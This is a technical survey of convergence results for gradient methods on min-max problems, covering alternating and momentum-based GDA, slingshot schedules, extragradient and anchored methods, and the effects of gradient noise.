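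For general functions, a result from 2022 had shown that alternating GDA needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps once it is close enough to the solution, against κ² log(1/ε) for simultaneous GDA. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, proved an advantage from any starting point. They use three condition numbers: κₓ and κᵧ for the curvature in each variable, and κₓᵧ for the strength of the coupling between them. Leaving out the factor log(1/ε), the orders are

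simultaneous: κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ²,

alternating: at most κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ(√κₓ + √κᵧ).

The first bound is exact for the best constant step sizes, but the bound for alternation may not be tight. If all three numbers equal κ, the first bound grows as κ² and the bound for alternation as κ^1.5. If the coupling is weak, with κₓᵧ below the square root of the larger of κₓ and κᵧ, both bounds are of order κₓ + κᵧ and alternation has no proven advantage.

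Lee and colleagues also designed Alex-GDA, a variant that alternates updates and takes each gradient at an extrapolated point. It needs on the order of κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ steps, the same as extragradient, but uses half as many gradients per step. It also converges on bilinear problems. But extrapolation is a form of look-ahead, so Alex-GDA does not show whether GDA can do without look-ahead.

### Why momentum has to be negative

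Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous move to each step:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)) + β(z(t) − z(t−1)).

In minimisation, a positive momentum coefficient β speeds up progress along directions in which the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Around a saddle point, the direction keeps turning as the iterates circle the point. The last move points out of the circle by the time the method repeats it, so a positive β pushes the iterates outward. A negative β subtracts part of the last move and pulls them inward.

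Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, found that this pull is strong enough only when the players alternate. An expansion of the eigenvalues for small η shows why. If both players use the same β between −1 and 1, the squared distance to the saddle point of xy changes per step, on average, by a fraction of about

simultaneous: η²(1 + β)/(1 − β)³,

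alternating: 2βη²/(1 − β)³.

| β | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12η² | +8η² |
| 0 | +η² | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.15η² | −0.30η² |

With simultaneous updates, negative momentum can reduce the outward drift but not eliminate it. Alternating updates have no outward drift even without momentum (β = 0), so any small negative β makes the iterates move inward.

Gidel and colleagues proved that alternating updates converge at a linear rate on bilinear problems, even when one player uses momentum β = −1/2 and the other uses none. They also proved that simultaneous updates diverge when β ≥ −1/16, and in numerical tests they found no setting that converges for lower β. On xy with η = 0.5 and β = −1/2 for both players, 20 alternating steps from (1, 0) end at a distance of 0.51 from the saddle point. Extragradient ends at 0.125 but computes twice as many gradients.

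They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The generator's momentum stayed at 0.5 while the discriminator's varied, and negative values generally gave better samples and higher inception scores. These runs used the original generator objective, which most practitioners avoid because it is notoriously hard to train with. The results show that negative momentum can help on a difficult problem, but not that it improves a standard GAN.

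### The κ^1.5 barrier and how alternation avoids it

For some years negative momentum seemed to be a slower method than extragradient. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization*, showed that on strongly convex-concave problems, with suitable constant η and β, it needs on the order of κ^1.5 log(1/ε) steps near the solution. The dependence on κ is better than GDA's κ² but worse than extragradient's κ. They also proved that no other constant η and β improve the order.

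The analysis covers only simultaneous updates. A rough calculation gives the exponent of κ. In a direction with curvature L and no rotation, momentum is stable only if 1 + β > ηL/2. In a direction that mostly rotates, with β close to −1, curvature reduces the squared distance to the solution by a fraction of about ημ per step. Outward drift increases it by a fraction of about η²L²(1 + β)/8, which the stability condition makes at least about η³L³/16. The iterates converge only if the reduction exceeds the increase, which requires η < 4/(L√κ). The reduction per step, ημ, is then below 4/κ^1.5.

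Under alternation the drift is zero or inward, so nothing forces η below the order of 1/L, and ημ can be of order 1/κ. Shugart and colleagues turned this into a theorem in April 2026. They analysed alternating GDA with

η = 1/(5L), β = −1/2

for both players. If f is μ-strongly convex-concave,

‖z(T) − z*‖² ≤ 6(1 − 1/(5κ))^T ‖z(0) − z*‖²,

so the method needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, the best possible order. If f is only convex-concave,

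(1/T) Σ ‖F(z(t))‖² ≤ 300L²‖z(0) − z*‖²/T,

where the sum runs over the first T iterates. This was the first proof that negative momentum converges for all smooth convex-concave functions.

The second bound limits the mean of the squared norms, so it applies to the best iterate or, in expectation, to one picked at random. It gives no rate for the last iterate. The parameters were chosen to keep the proof simple, and they make the method slow on easy problems. For example, on xy, the squared distance falls by only about 1.2% per step.

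The proof uses a quadratic Lyapunov function of the position, the gradient and the last move. Shugart and colleagues found it with the help of a numerical search over possible proofs and verified it symbolically. They used convexity in x and concavity in y separately, including at points the method never visits, such as the old x paired with the new y, because monotonicity of F at the iterates was too weak.

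### Which step sizes can work

Momentum still adds something to GDA. Shugart and Altschuler asked in 2025 whether plain simultaneous GDA could converge through its step sizes alone. Let x use step α and y use step β, which from here on is a step size and not a momentum. On xy, one step has the matrix

(1, −α; β, 1),

written row by row, with determinant 1 + αβ. Three familiar kinds of schedule cannot work:

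- If all steps are nonnegative, every determinant is at least 1, so a disc of starting points can never shrink to the origin.
- If α = β at every step, the determinant is 1 + α². This is again at least 1, even when the steps are negative.
- If α and β are constant, the eigenvalues are 1 ± √(−αβ). When αβ ≥ 0 they have absolute value √(1 + αβ), which is at least 1. When αβ < 0 they are real and one of them is greater than 1.

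A working schedule must therefore vary over time, treat the players differently and sometimes use a negative step, which moves a player against their own interest. Shugart and Altschuler call their schedules "slingshot" schedules. The simplest uses α = h, β = −h in one step and α = −h, β = h in the next. Multiplying the two matrices, with the second step on the left, gives

(1, h; h, 1)(1, −h; −h, 1) = (1 − h², 0; 0, 1 − h²).

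Each pair of steps multiplies both coordinates by 1 − h². From (1, 0) with h = 0.5, the first step goes to (1, −0.5), which is farther from the saddle point, and the second goes to (0.75, 0). After twenty steps, or ten pairs, the remaining distance is 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056 of the starting distance, less than half of what remains after extragradient uses 40 gradients at η = 0.5. With h = 1, a single pair of steps reaches the saddle point exactly.

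The two moves nearly cancel, as in parallel parking, where a car goes forward and back and ends up slightly to one side. The remaining movement is of order h² and reduces ‖F(z)‖². It is in the same direction as the term that consensus optimisation adds to GDA. On a bilinear problem, each pair of moves is exactly one step of gradient descent on ½‖F(z)‖² with step size h².

That equivalence allows the use of a classical acceleration technique. For xᵀBy, a pair multiplies the error for singular value σ by 1 − h²σ², so h = 1/σ removes that error. Varying h by a formula that David Young published in 1953 for quadratic minimisation reduces the errors across a whole range of singular values. If the largest singular value is r times the smallest nonzero one, the method needs on the order of r log(1/ε) steps. Extragradient, the optimistic gradient method and negative momentum have known rates of order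 r² log(1/ε) on these problems. The slingshot rate is exactly the best possible for any method that only combines gradients, but the user must know the range of singular values and fix the number of steps in advance.

### A schedule for general convex-concave functions

Equal and opposite steps can fail when the gradient is not linear. Let f depend only on x and equal x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − 1/2 beyond that. At x = 5 the slope is 1, so a step of 0.5 moves x to 4.5 and a step of −0.5 moves it back to 5. Each player therefore needs some net forward movement.

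The schedule for general f flips a coin before each pair of steps:

- heads: x takes steps h and 0, and y takes steps −h and h;
- tails: x takes steps −h and h, and y takes steps h and 0.

Each player now moves forward by h/2 per pair on average. On xy, the expected squared distance changes by a factor of 1 − h²/2 + h⁴/2 per pair. At h = 0.5, the root-mean-square distance after 20 steps is 0.61, compared with 0.056 for the bilinear schedule, so the more general schedule converges much more slowly on this example.

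For h < 1/(3L) and any smooth convex-concave f, Shugart and Altschuler prove that the expected value of ‖F(z)‖², averaged over the starting points of T pairs, is at most

2‖z(0) − z*‖²/(h²(1 − 3Lh)T).

As with negative momentum, this guarantee covers the best iterate or a random one. The last iterate has guarantees in more structured cases. If f is strongly convex-concave, the last iterate's expected squared distance to the saddle point falls by a factor of 1 − hμ per pair for h up to 1/(3L), so the number of steps is again of order κ log(1/ε). For bilinear and other quadratic convex-concave functions, the tailored schedules guarantee that the last iterate converges without randomness. Shugart and Altschuler conjecture that the coin flips are unnecessary in general too.

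### The limits of the monotone-operator view

Most theory since the 1970s has treated a min-max problem as the search for a zero of a monotone operator F, without regard to which coordinates belong to which player. In that framework, no choice of step sizes can fix GDA, because the update z − ηF(z) uses the same real step size for both players at each step, and this symmetric schedule fails on xy. The slingshot schedule cannot be defined for a general monotone operator because it depends on which variables belong to the minimising player and which to the maximising player. Ignoring this distinction also made negative momentum look limited to κ^1.5.

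The generic view is valid, and someone who only wants a method that works loses little by adopting it. Extragradient needs only monotonicity and a Lipschitz F, and it reaches the same orders of convergence as both new methods on smooth convex-concave and strongly convex-concave problems. But the generic view is an unreliable guide to what is impossible, because a lower bound for algorithms that treat all coordinates alike may not hold for an algorithm that separates the players.

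The practical evidence is uneven. Alternation has long been common in GAN training, partly because it needs no copy of the old weights. Negative momentum was tested on GANs in 2018, while the 2026 paper illustrates its theorems on functions of two variables. Shugart and Altschuler tested slingshot schedules only on bilinear problems. In one test, with 100 variables per player and each singular value half the previous one, the schedule for quadratic functions reduced ‖F(z)‖² to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in 10,000 steps, far lower than extragradient, the optimistic gradient method and an anchored method did. Nobody has yet shown that slingshot schedules keep their guarantees with constraints or noisy gradients. Noise is a particular concern because each pair of steps makes progress of order h² by cancelling two moves of order h, and a small error in either gradient can spoil the cancellation. Even rounding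 errors matter when a schedule contains very large steps, so Shugart and Altschuler give an ordering of the steps for bilinear problems that limits these errors.

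## From 2019: How fast the last iterate converges with exact gradients

Extragradient's averaged iterates reach a gap of order 1/T, the best possible order, but averaging is poorly suited to neural networks and repeated games. In a game, the average can converge while the strategies themselves cycle forever. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) point out in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that a uniform average also gives each new observation less weight than the one before, which is an unnatural way for an economic agent to learn.

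Korpelevich had already proved that the last iterate converges, but without a rate. Let D be the starting distance ‖z(0) − z*‖. The inequality in that proof limits a sum of squares:

‖F(z(0))‖² + … + ‖F(z(T))‖² ≤ D²/(η²(1 − η²L²)).

With η proportional to 1/L, at least one of these iterates has ‖F‖ of order LD/√T or lower. But ‖F‖ might rise again afterwards, so the inequality alone gives no rate for the last iterate. (Many papers state rates for ‖F‖², which turns 1/√T into 1/T. All the rates below are for ‖F‖ itself.)

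### The last iterate lags behind the average

Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved that the gap of extragradient's last iterate is of order 1/√T in the worst case. Their hard examples are copies of νxy, where the constant ν > 0 sets the strength of the coupling. On this function ‖F(z)‖ = ν‖z‖, and each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by 1 − η²ν² + η⁴ν⁴. A small ν makes F small from the start, but it also slows convergence. For a run of T steps the worst choice is about ν = 1/(η√T). The distance then falls only to about 0.61D, which leaves

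‖F(z(T))‖ ≈ 0.61D/(η√T).

The restricted gap, with competitors up to D from the saddle point in each variable, is at least D times this number.

If η = 0.5, D = 1 and T = 10,000, then ν = 0.02 and the last iterate has ‖F‖ ≈ 0.012. At the average w̄ of the trial points, ‖F‖ is about a hundred times smaller. The displacement argument used earlier for GDA's averages gives ‖F(w̄)‖ = ‖z(0) − z(T)‖/(ηT) ≈ 0.00011.

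Each T has its own hard example. On any fixed bilinear problem the last iterate converges exponentially, so it eventually overtakes the average.

The lower bound covers every method that repeats one fixed update with at most k gradients per step. On νxy, such an update multiplies z by

I + q₁νR + q₂ν²R² + …,

where R is a quarter turn and the coefficients q₁, q₂, … never change. Since R² = −I, the even powers add up to a plain multiple of z, 1 − q₂ν² + …. The odd powers contribute a vector at right angles to z, which can only lengthen the result. The distance therefore shrinks by at most a fraction of order ν² per step, which is too little over T steps when ν is near 1/√T. Golowich and colleagues conclude that some bilinear function leaves ‖F(z(T))‖ at LD/(k√(20T)) or more. Averaging escapes this bound because the weight on each iterate changes as T grows. Letting extragradient's step sizes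 decrease during the run does not help.

### Removing an assumption about second derivatives

For the matching upper bound, Golowich and colleagues assumed that the matrix of derivatives of F is itself Lipschitz, with constant Λ. The bound on the sum of squares guarantees a good iterate, and they used Λ to show that ‖F‖ grows very little after it. The step size could not exceed 5/(ΛD), so a large Λ weakened the guarantee. They believed that a rate of 1/√T needed this assumption.

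It does not. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, proved that ‖F‖ never increases from one extragradient iterate to the next. A short version of the argument starts from the values a = F(z), b = F(w) and c = F(z′) at the old point, the trial point and the new point. Expanding the squares confirms that

‖a‖² − ‖c‖² = 2⟨a − c, b⟩ + ‖b − a‖² − ‖b − c‖².

Since z − z′ = ηb, monotonicity makes the inner product non-negative. Since w − z′ = η(b − a), the Lipschitz bound gives ‖b − c‖ ≤ ηL‖b − a‖. So if ηL ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at least 0 and ‖c‖ ≤ ‖a‖.

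No earlier iterate then has a smaller ‖F‖ than the last one, and the sum of squares gives

‖F(z(T))‖ ≤ D/(η√((1 − η²L²)(T + 1))).

At η = 1/(√2·L) this bound is 2LD/√(T + 1). The worst νxy reaches about 0.86LD/√T at the same step size, so the constant can't be improved much. The practical gain is modest, because a program with exact gradients could always store the iterate with the smallest ‖F‖.

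Gorbunov and colleagues found their own, slightly longer proof by computer. They searched for the worst possible F by optimising over its values at a few points, subject to the monotonicity and Lipschitz inequalities. They used the numerical solution to work out which inequalities to add together, and with what weights. Similar calculations showed that ‖F‖ can rise if the actual step is at most half as long as the trial step.

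They had first hoped for an easier route. Plain gradient steps on an operator G converge at rate 1/√T if G is cocoercive, meaning that for some constant ℓ

‖G(z) − G(w)‖² ≤ ℓ⟨G(z) − G(w), z − w⟩ for all z and w.

The implicit step is a gradient step on a cocoercive operator. Extragradient approximates it with a gradient step on G(z) = F(z − ηF(z)). This operator is cocoercive when F is linear, but not for every monotone, Lipschitz F.

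### The optimistic gradient method

Extragradient is poorly suited to repeated games, because players observe gradients only at the strategies they play. If a player uses every other round for a trial step, a hostile opponent can make the player's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The optimistic gradient method needs only one gradient per round, and with suitable step sizes its regret grows no faster than √T.

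Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis proved that its last iterate also converges at rate 1/√T, again with a Lipschitz matrix of derivatives. This proof is harder because ‖F‖ can rise from one iterate to the next. For example, if F(z) = z, the previous point was 1 and the current point is 0, then the current point is the solution, but the previous gradient moves the next point to η. They therefore built a Lyapunov function that depends on how F behaves at later iterates. Their bound is 9,000LD/√T even with the longest step the theorem can allow, 1/(150L), though they did not try to reduce the constants.

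In 2022 Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel proved the rate for the optimistic gradient method without the extra assumption, as did Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng. According to Cai and Zheng, both results allow constraints. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng also proved the same for extragradient.

F need not be zero at a constrained solution, so these proofs replace ‖F‖ with the tangent residual. This is the smallest length F(z) + c can have when c is either zero or a vector that points straight out of the permitted set at z. For example, when minimising x over x ≥ 0, F equals 1 at the solution x = 0, but c = −1 cancels it, so the tangent residual is 0.

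### Halpern's iteration

Faster convergence of the last iterate came from an older idea. In 1967 Halpern studied maps S that never increase the distance between two points. Simply repeating such a map may never reach a fixed point, as a rotation shows. Halpern's iteration mixes the starting point back in at every step, with a weight that shrinks. In its best-known form it is

z(t+1) = z(0)/(t + 2) + (1 − 1/(t + 2))·S(z(t)).

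The starting point z(0) is the anchor. If S is a quarter turn about the origin and z(0) = (1, 0), the plain iterates cycle through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Halpern's iterates are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/3) and (0, 0), and later iterates z(t) stay within √2/(t + 1) of the origin.

These points are exactly the running averages of the plain iterates. The same is true whenever S is linear, because S then maps the average of some points to the average of their images. On linear problems, the last anchored iterate is therefore the average of the plain iterates. On nonlinear problems, the anchored iterates and the averages differ, and anchoring does not rely on the convexity argument that justifies averaging.

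*Anchored Extra-Proximal Methods* (Jiang and Yoon, 2026) reviews the theory that followed. Lieder proved that ‖z(t) − S(z(t))‖ ≤ 2D/(t + 1) for any such S with a fixed point at distance D from the start. No deterministic method that only evaluates S can guarantee a smaller bound. For saddle points, S can be the implicit step, whose fixed points are the saddle points. This gives ‖F‖ of order 1/T, but every step requires solving an equation. For linear programmes, PDHG provides an implicit step that takes little computation, which is why cuPDLPx and H-PDLP can use anchoring directly.

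Adding the same pull to GDA gives an explicit update:

z(t+1) = z(t) − η(t)F(z(t)) + β(t)(z(0) − z(t)),

where β(t) is the weight of the anchor. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, interpret the pull as temporary curvature. The update is a GDA step on F(z) + (β/η)(z − z(0)), which is strongly monotone with constant β/η. Constant curvature of this kind would shift the solution toward the starting point, so β/η has to shrink to zero.

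### Extra anchored gradient

Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, combined anchoring with a trial step. Their extra anchored gradient method (EAG) uses β = 1/(t + 2) and computes

w = z + β(z(0) − z) − ηF(z),

z′ = z + β(z(0) − z) − ηF(w).

With η = 1/(8L), EAG's last iterate satisfies ‖F(z(T))‖ ≤ 16.2LD/(T + 1). A step size that decreases slowly from 0.618/L to about 0.437/L lowers the constant to 5.2. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods*, a 2021 paper by Lee and Kim, describes EAG as the first explicit method with this rate. Earlier anchored methods with nearly this rate needed an inner loop to approximate the implicit step.

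The anchored flow shows where 1/T comes from:

dz/dt = −F(z) + (z(0) − z)/t.

On xy, the rescaled path s = t·z obeys ds/dt = z(0) − F(s), so s again moves in a circle, with its centre at distance D from the origin. Since s starts at the origin, it stays within 2D of the origin, which gives ‖z(t)‖ ≤ 2D/t.

For a general convex-concave f, Yoon and Ryu use the Lyapunov function

V(t) = A(t)‖F(z(t))‖² + B(t)⟨F(z(t)), z(t) − z(0)⟩,

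where B(t) = t + 1 and A(t) = η(t)(t + 1)(t + 2)/2. Most of the work is in proving that V never increases. Monotonicity then lets z* replace z(t) in the inner product, which is therefore at least −D‖F(z(t))‖. Hence

A(t)‖F(z(t))‖² ≤ V(0) + B(t)D‖F(z(t))‖.

Because A grows like t² and B like t, ‖F(z(t))‖ has to fall like 1/t.

In the example 0.02xy with T = 10,000, EAG with η = 1/8 leaves ‖F‖ at no more than about 0.0016, compared with 0.012 for extragradient at η = 0.5. On an easy problem, the anchor slows convergence. After 1,000 steps on xy with η = 1/8, EAG is about 0.008 from the saddle point and extragradient about 0.0004. Yoon and Ryu tested EAG on two functions modelled on worst-case examples, so their plots show the guaranteed rate rather than typical performance. The restarts in cuPDLPx and H-PDLP reduce the slowdown caused by the anchor by moving it closer to the solution.

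### The limit for gradient methods

Yoon and Ryu also proved that the order 1/T is optimal. For every T there is a bilinear function, with at least T + 2 variables per player, on which ‖F‖ after T steps is at least about LD/(T + 1). Their example has the form ⟨Ax − b, y − c⟩ with a symmetric matrix A. A gradient method that starts at zero can reach only linear combinations of b, Ab, A²b and so on, and for a suitable A no combination of the first T of these comes close to solving Ax = b. The proof also covers methods that update x and y separately, so neither alternating updates nor slingshot schedules can improve on this order. If each EAG step is counted as two gradient evaluations, EAG's best constant is about ten times the lower bound.

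Methods that use derivatives of F can converge faster. When the matrix of these derivatives is Lipschitz, Jiang and Yoon use it to reach a rate of order T^(−5/2), up to logarithmic factors, and prove a matching lower bound. Each step takes more computation because it requires solving at least one linear system.

An anchored method can reach EAG's 1/T rate with one gradient per step instead of two. Tran-Dinh and Luo added an anchor to Popov's method in 2021. Sohrabi and colleagues generalised this anchored method by letting the trial step and the actual step have different sizes. With one gradient per step and step sizes just below their limit, they prove that ‖F(z(T))‖ is at most about 16.2LD/(T + 6).

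### Anchoring without look-ahead

Anchored GDA drops the look-ahead. On xy, a GDA step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², while the anchor's pull removes a fraction of about 2β. The pull outweighs this growth only if η² is below about 2β. Since β must shrink to zero, η must too, roughly like √β. The iterates settle where the gradient step and the pull nearly cancel, so ‖F‖ is about βD/η. If β is of order 1/t and η of order 1/√t, then ‖F‖ is of order 1/√t.

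Ryu, Yuan and Yin came close to that rate in 2019. They used

η(t) = (1 − p)/(t + 1)^p, β(t) = (1 − p)γ/(t + 1),

with γ ≥ 2 and p strictly between 1/2 and 1, and proved that ‖F‖ is of order 1/T^(1−p). Choosing p = 0.51 gives 1/T^0.49. For any p above 1/2, η² eventually becomes negligible compared with β, so the outward drift of GDA drops out. Their proof modelled the method as a continuous flow, which has no such drift. At p = 1/2 the drift and the pull are of the same order, and a proof has to compare their constants.

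In April 2026 an AI system at Google DeepMind settled this case on its own. It wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, present the argument in ordinary mathematics. The schedule is

η(t) = 1/(L√(t + γ)), β(t) = γ/(t + γ), with γ ≥ 2,

and ‖F(z(T))‖ is then of order 1/√T for every monotone F with Lipschitz constant L and at least one zero. The proof works with the discrete steps throughout and has three stages.

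It starts by showing that the iterates stay bounded. Monotonicity and the Lipschitz bound give

‖z(t+1) − z*‖² ≤ (1 − β + 1.5η²L²)‖z(t) − z*‖² + (β + 2β²)D².

Let γ = 2 and s = t + 2, so β = 2/s and η²L² = 1/s. If ‖z(t) − z*‖² is at most 12D², the right-hand side is at most (12 − 4/s + 8/s²)D², which is at most 12D² because s is at least 2. By induction, every iterate stays within √12·D of the saddle point, and so within 4.5D of the anchor. The same bound holds for larger γ.

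Next come the differences d(t) = z(t+1) − z(t). Subtracting one update from the next gives an exact recurrence,

d(t+1) = a·d(t) − η(t+1)(F(z(t+1)) − F(z(t))) + e·(z(0) − z(t)).

With s = t + γ, the coefficient a is about 1 − (γ + 1/2)/s, and e is of order 1/s². Monotonicity limits the squared length of the first two terms together to (a² + η²L²)‖d(t)‖², which is about (1 − 2γ/s)‖d(t)‖². The drift contributes +1/s to this factor and the other terms −(2γ + 1)/s, so the differences shrink. The proof needs only the weaker inequality

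‖d(t+1)‖ ≤ (1 − 1.15/(s + 1))‖d(t)‖ + 4.5γD/s².

Because 1.15 is greater than 1, the first term shrinks ‖d(t)‖ fast enough for it to fall like 1/t despite the second term.

The last stage converts this into a bound on the gradient. Rearranging the update gives

η(t)F(z(t)) = β(t)(z(0) − z(t)) − d(t).

Both terms on the right are of order 1/t. Dividing by η(t), which is of order 1/√t, leaves ‖F(z(t))‖ of order 1/√t.

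The theorem's constants are loose. At γ = 2 it guarantees a bound of about 188LD/√(T + 2), which is 1.9 after 10,000 steps on xy from distance 1, while the true value is about 0.02. Surina and colleagues derive the inequality with 1.15 only approximately and rely on the Lean proof for the exact derivation. Cai and Zheng soon gave a short exact derivation by hand, with 9/8 in place of 1.15.

Cai and Zheng also extended the method to constraints, which Ryu, Yuan and Yin had left as an open direction. Their version moves to the nearest permitted point after each anchored step. To reuse the proof, they treat that correction as part of the gradient. If u is the point before the correction, let c(t+1) = (u − z(t+1))/η(t). This vector points straight out of the permitted set at z(t+1), or is zero, and the update becomes

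z(t+1) = z(t) − η(t)(F(z(t)) + c(t+1)) + β(t)(z(0) − z(t)).

This has the same form as the unconstrained update, so the three stages carry over and give a tangent residual of order 1/√T.

With exact gradients, anchored GDA is still slower in the worst case than the anchored optimistic method, which also uses one gradient per step. The main advantage of anchored GDA is how it behaves under noise, which the next section covers. The table gives worst-case orders for smooth, unconstrained convex-concave problems.

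| Method | Gradients per step | ‖F‖ at the last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1 | Diverges on xy |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/√T |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 1/√T |
| Anchored GDA | 1 | 1/√T |
| Extra anchored gradient | 2 | 1/T |
| Anchored optimistic gradient | 1 | 1/T |

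## From 2019: How noise affects the last iterate

Extragradient fixes GDA's failure to converge on f(x, y) = xy only when the gradients are exact. With noisy gradients, its last iterate does not converge to the saddle point, even with smaller steps.

Let every gradient of xy carry independent noise with mean zero and total variance σ², and let E(t) be the expected squared distance from the saddle point after t steps. The noise has mean zero, so its products with the other terms average out and only its variance remains. For GDA this gives

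E(t+1) = (1 + η²)E(t) + η²σ².

The sum E(t) + σ² therefore grows by a factor of exactly 1 + η² per step. At η = 0.1, a run that starts at the saddle point has an expected squared distance of about σ² after 70 steps.

An extragradient step queries the oracle twice. The noise in the trial gradient reaches the new point multiplied by η², and the noise in the update gradient reaches it multiplied by η, so

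E(t+1) = (1 − η² + η⁴)E(t) + (η² + η⁴)σ².

E(t) now settles at

σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²),

which is 1.67σ² at η = 0.5 and 1.02σ² at η = 0.1. As η shrinks, the level approaches σ² and not zero. The look-ahead removes about η²E(t) per step while the noise adds about η²σ², and these balance at E(t) = σ² however small η is.

Changing the step size during the run does not help either. If E(t) is at least σ², the recursion makes E(t+1) at least (1 + 2η⁴)σ², so no sequence of step sizes can bring the expected squared distance from above σ² to below it. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues proved in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) that the iterates stay a positive distance from the solution on average, for every step-size schedule and any amount of noise, as long as the trial step and the update step are the same size. The optimistic gradient method can also fail on bilinear problems.

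The averaged iterates still converge at a rate of 1/√T, so the problem is limited to the last iterate. Storing the best iterate is no longer an easy fix, because a single noisy evaluation of F(z) has an error of size σ and cannot identify the point with the smallest ‖F‖.

Strong curvature changes the balance, because its inward pull is of order η while the noise still adds only η²σ². On μx²/2 + bxy − μy²/2, even GDA settles at

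ησ²/(2μ − ηL²),

which shrinks with η. For the earlier example 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², the level is 0.053σ² at η = 0.01 and 0.005σ² at η = 0.001. With steps of order 1/t, the expected squared distance falls like 1/t. All the remedies below either create a pull that outweighs the noise or reduce the noise itself.

### Long trial steps and short updates

In the extragradient recursion, the inward pull comes from the product of the two step sizes, while nearly all the noise comes from the update. Hsieh and colleagues therefore separated them. With a trial step γ and an update step η,

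w = z − γ(F(z) + noise),

z′ = z − η(F(w) + noise).

On xy the expected squared distance now settles at

η(1 + γ²)σ²/(2γ − η(1 + γ²)).

With γ fixed, this level goes to zero as η goes to zero. At γ = 0.5 it is 1.67σ² for η = 0.5, 0.067σ² for η = 0.05 and 0.013σ² for η = 0.01.

For a general monotone, Lipschitz F, the trial step must shrink as well. If F is linear, the noise in w averages out of F(w), but if F is curved, the average of F over noisy trial points differs from F at the average trial point. Hsieh and colleagues prove convergence to a solution with probability one when γ starts small enough and

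Σγη is infinite, while Ση² and Σγ²η are finite.

Steps of γ ~ t^(−1/3) and η ~ t^(−2/3) qualify. Equal steps cannot, because Σγη and Ση² would be the same sum.

A convergence rate requires a further assumption, that ‖F(z)‖ is at least a constant times the distance from z to the nearest solution. These steps then make the expected squared distance fall like t^(−1/3). For linear F, keeping γ fixed and taking η of order 1/t improves the rate to 1/t.

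The constant in that last rate can be very large. On νxy the pull is only about 2γην² per step, so η has to be of order 1/(γν²t), and the user must know roughly how weak the coupling ν is. Suppose instead that γ is fixed and one value of η must work for every ν over T steps. The noise keeps ‖F‖² near ησ²/(2γ), and if the coupling is so weak that the iterate has barely moved, ‖F‖² is still near D²/(γηT), where D is the starting distance. Balancing the two gives η of order 1/√T and ‖F‖ of order T^(−1/4). The same exponent appears below for quite different methods.

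### One sample or two

When the noise comes from sampling data, an extragradient step can use a fresh sample for each gradient or the same sample for both. The analysis of unequal steps assumes fresh samples. Yoon and Loizou (2026) show in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* that this choice can determine whether the method converges.

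A small example explains why. Let each sample be one of the functions

xy + ρ(x² − y²)/2 and xy − ρ(x² − y²)/2

with equal probability. They average to xy, and their gradients all vanish at the saddle point, so here the noise disappears as the iterates approach it. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of F for xy, so that J² = −I. The two samples have matrices J + ρI and J − ρI. The look-ahead adds γη times the product of two such matrices, applied to z. With fresh samples, the average product is J² = −I, which pulls inward. With a shared sample, it is the average of the squares, (ρ² − 1)I, which pushes outward when ρ > 1. Making η much smaller than γ does not help, because it leaves this outward push as the largest term.

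Yoon and Loizou prove that same-sample extragradient can diverge with probability one under the unequal steps that make the fresh-sample version converge. They also show that on a bounded set the same-sample version can converge to a point that is not a solution if no single Lipschitz constant holds for all samples.

Sharing one sample between the two steps can work better than drawing fresh samples. For example, if the samples are 2.5xy and −0.5xy and both steps have size η, the expected squared distance grows by about 1.25η² per step with fresh samples and shrinks by about 3.25η² with shared ones.

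### Variance reduction and larger batches

Variance reduction uses a shared sample for a different purpose, which is to cancel its own noise. In its classical form, the method occasionally computes the exact gradient over the whole dataset at a snapshot point s. For a sampled example i it then uses

Fᵢ(z) − Fᵢ(s) + F(s).

This estimate is correct on average, and its noise shrinks as z and s approach each other. If the examples are the functions (x − aᵢ)(y − bᵢ), their gradients differ only by constants, so the estimate is exact.

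Chavdarova and colleagues applied this idea to extragradient in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019). According to Hsieh and colleagues, the paper first showed that extragradient with a constant step can diverge geometrically if the noise has unbounded variance. It then proved that the variance-reduced version converges linearly on finite datasets when F is strongly monotone. Sohrabi and colleagues cite evidence that variance reduction has only a limited advantage over plain stochastic methods for deep networks. Variance reduction also needs repeated passes over the data, which a player in a repeated game or a learner with a stream of new data cannot make.

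STORM, a variance reduction method from 2019, avoids the full passes. It keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and updates it with a new sample ξ at both the new point and the old one:

v(t) = F(z(t); ξ) + (1 − α)(v(t−1) − F(z(t−1); ξ)).

The sample measures how much the gradient has changed, so the old estimate stays usable after the move. If the noise does not depend on z, the error of v follows

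new error = (1 − α)·(old error) + α·(new noise).

With α = 1/(t + 1), the error is the average of all the noise so far, and its variance is σ²/(t + 1).

Larger batches are a simpler way to reduce noise. Averaging m samples lowers the level for extragradient on xy to about σ²/m, so the batch has to keep growing for the last iterate to converge. Growing the batch wastes few samples on xy. If η = 0.5 and the batch grows by 20% per step, the latest batch eventually holds a sixth of all the samples used so far, and the distance falls like σ/√N, where N is the total number of samples.

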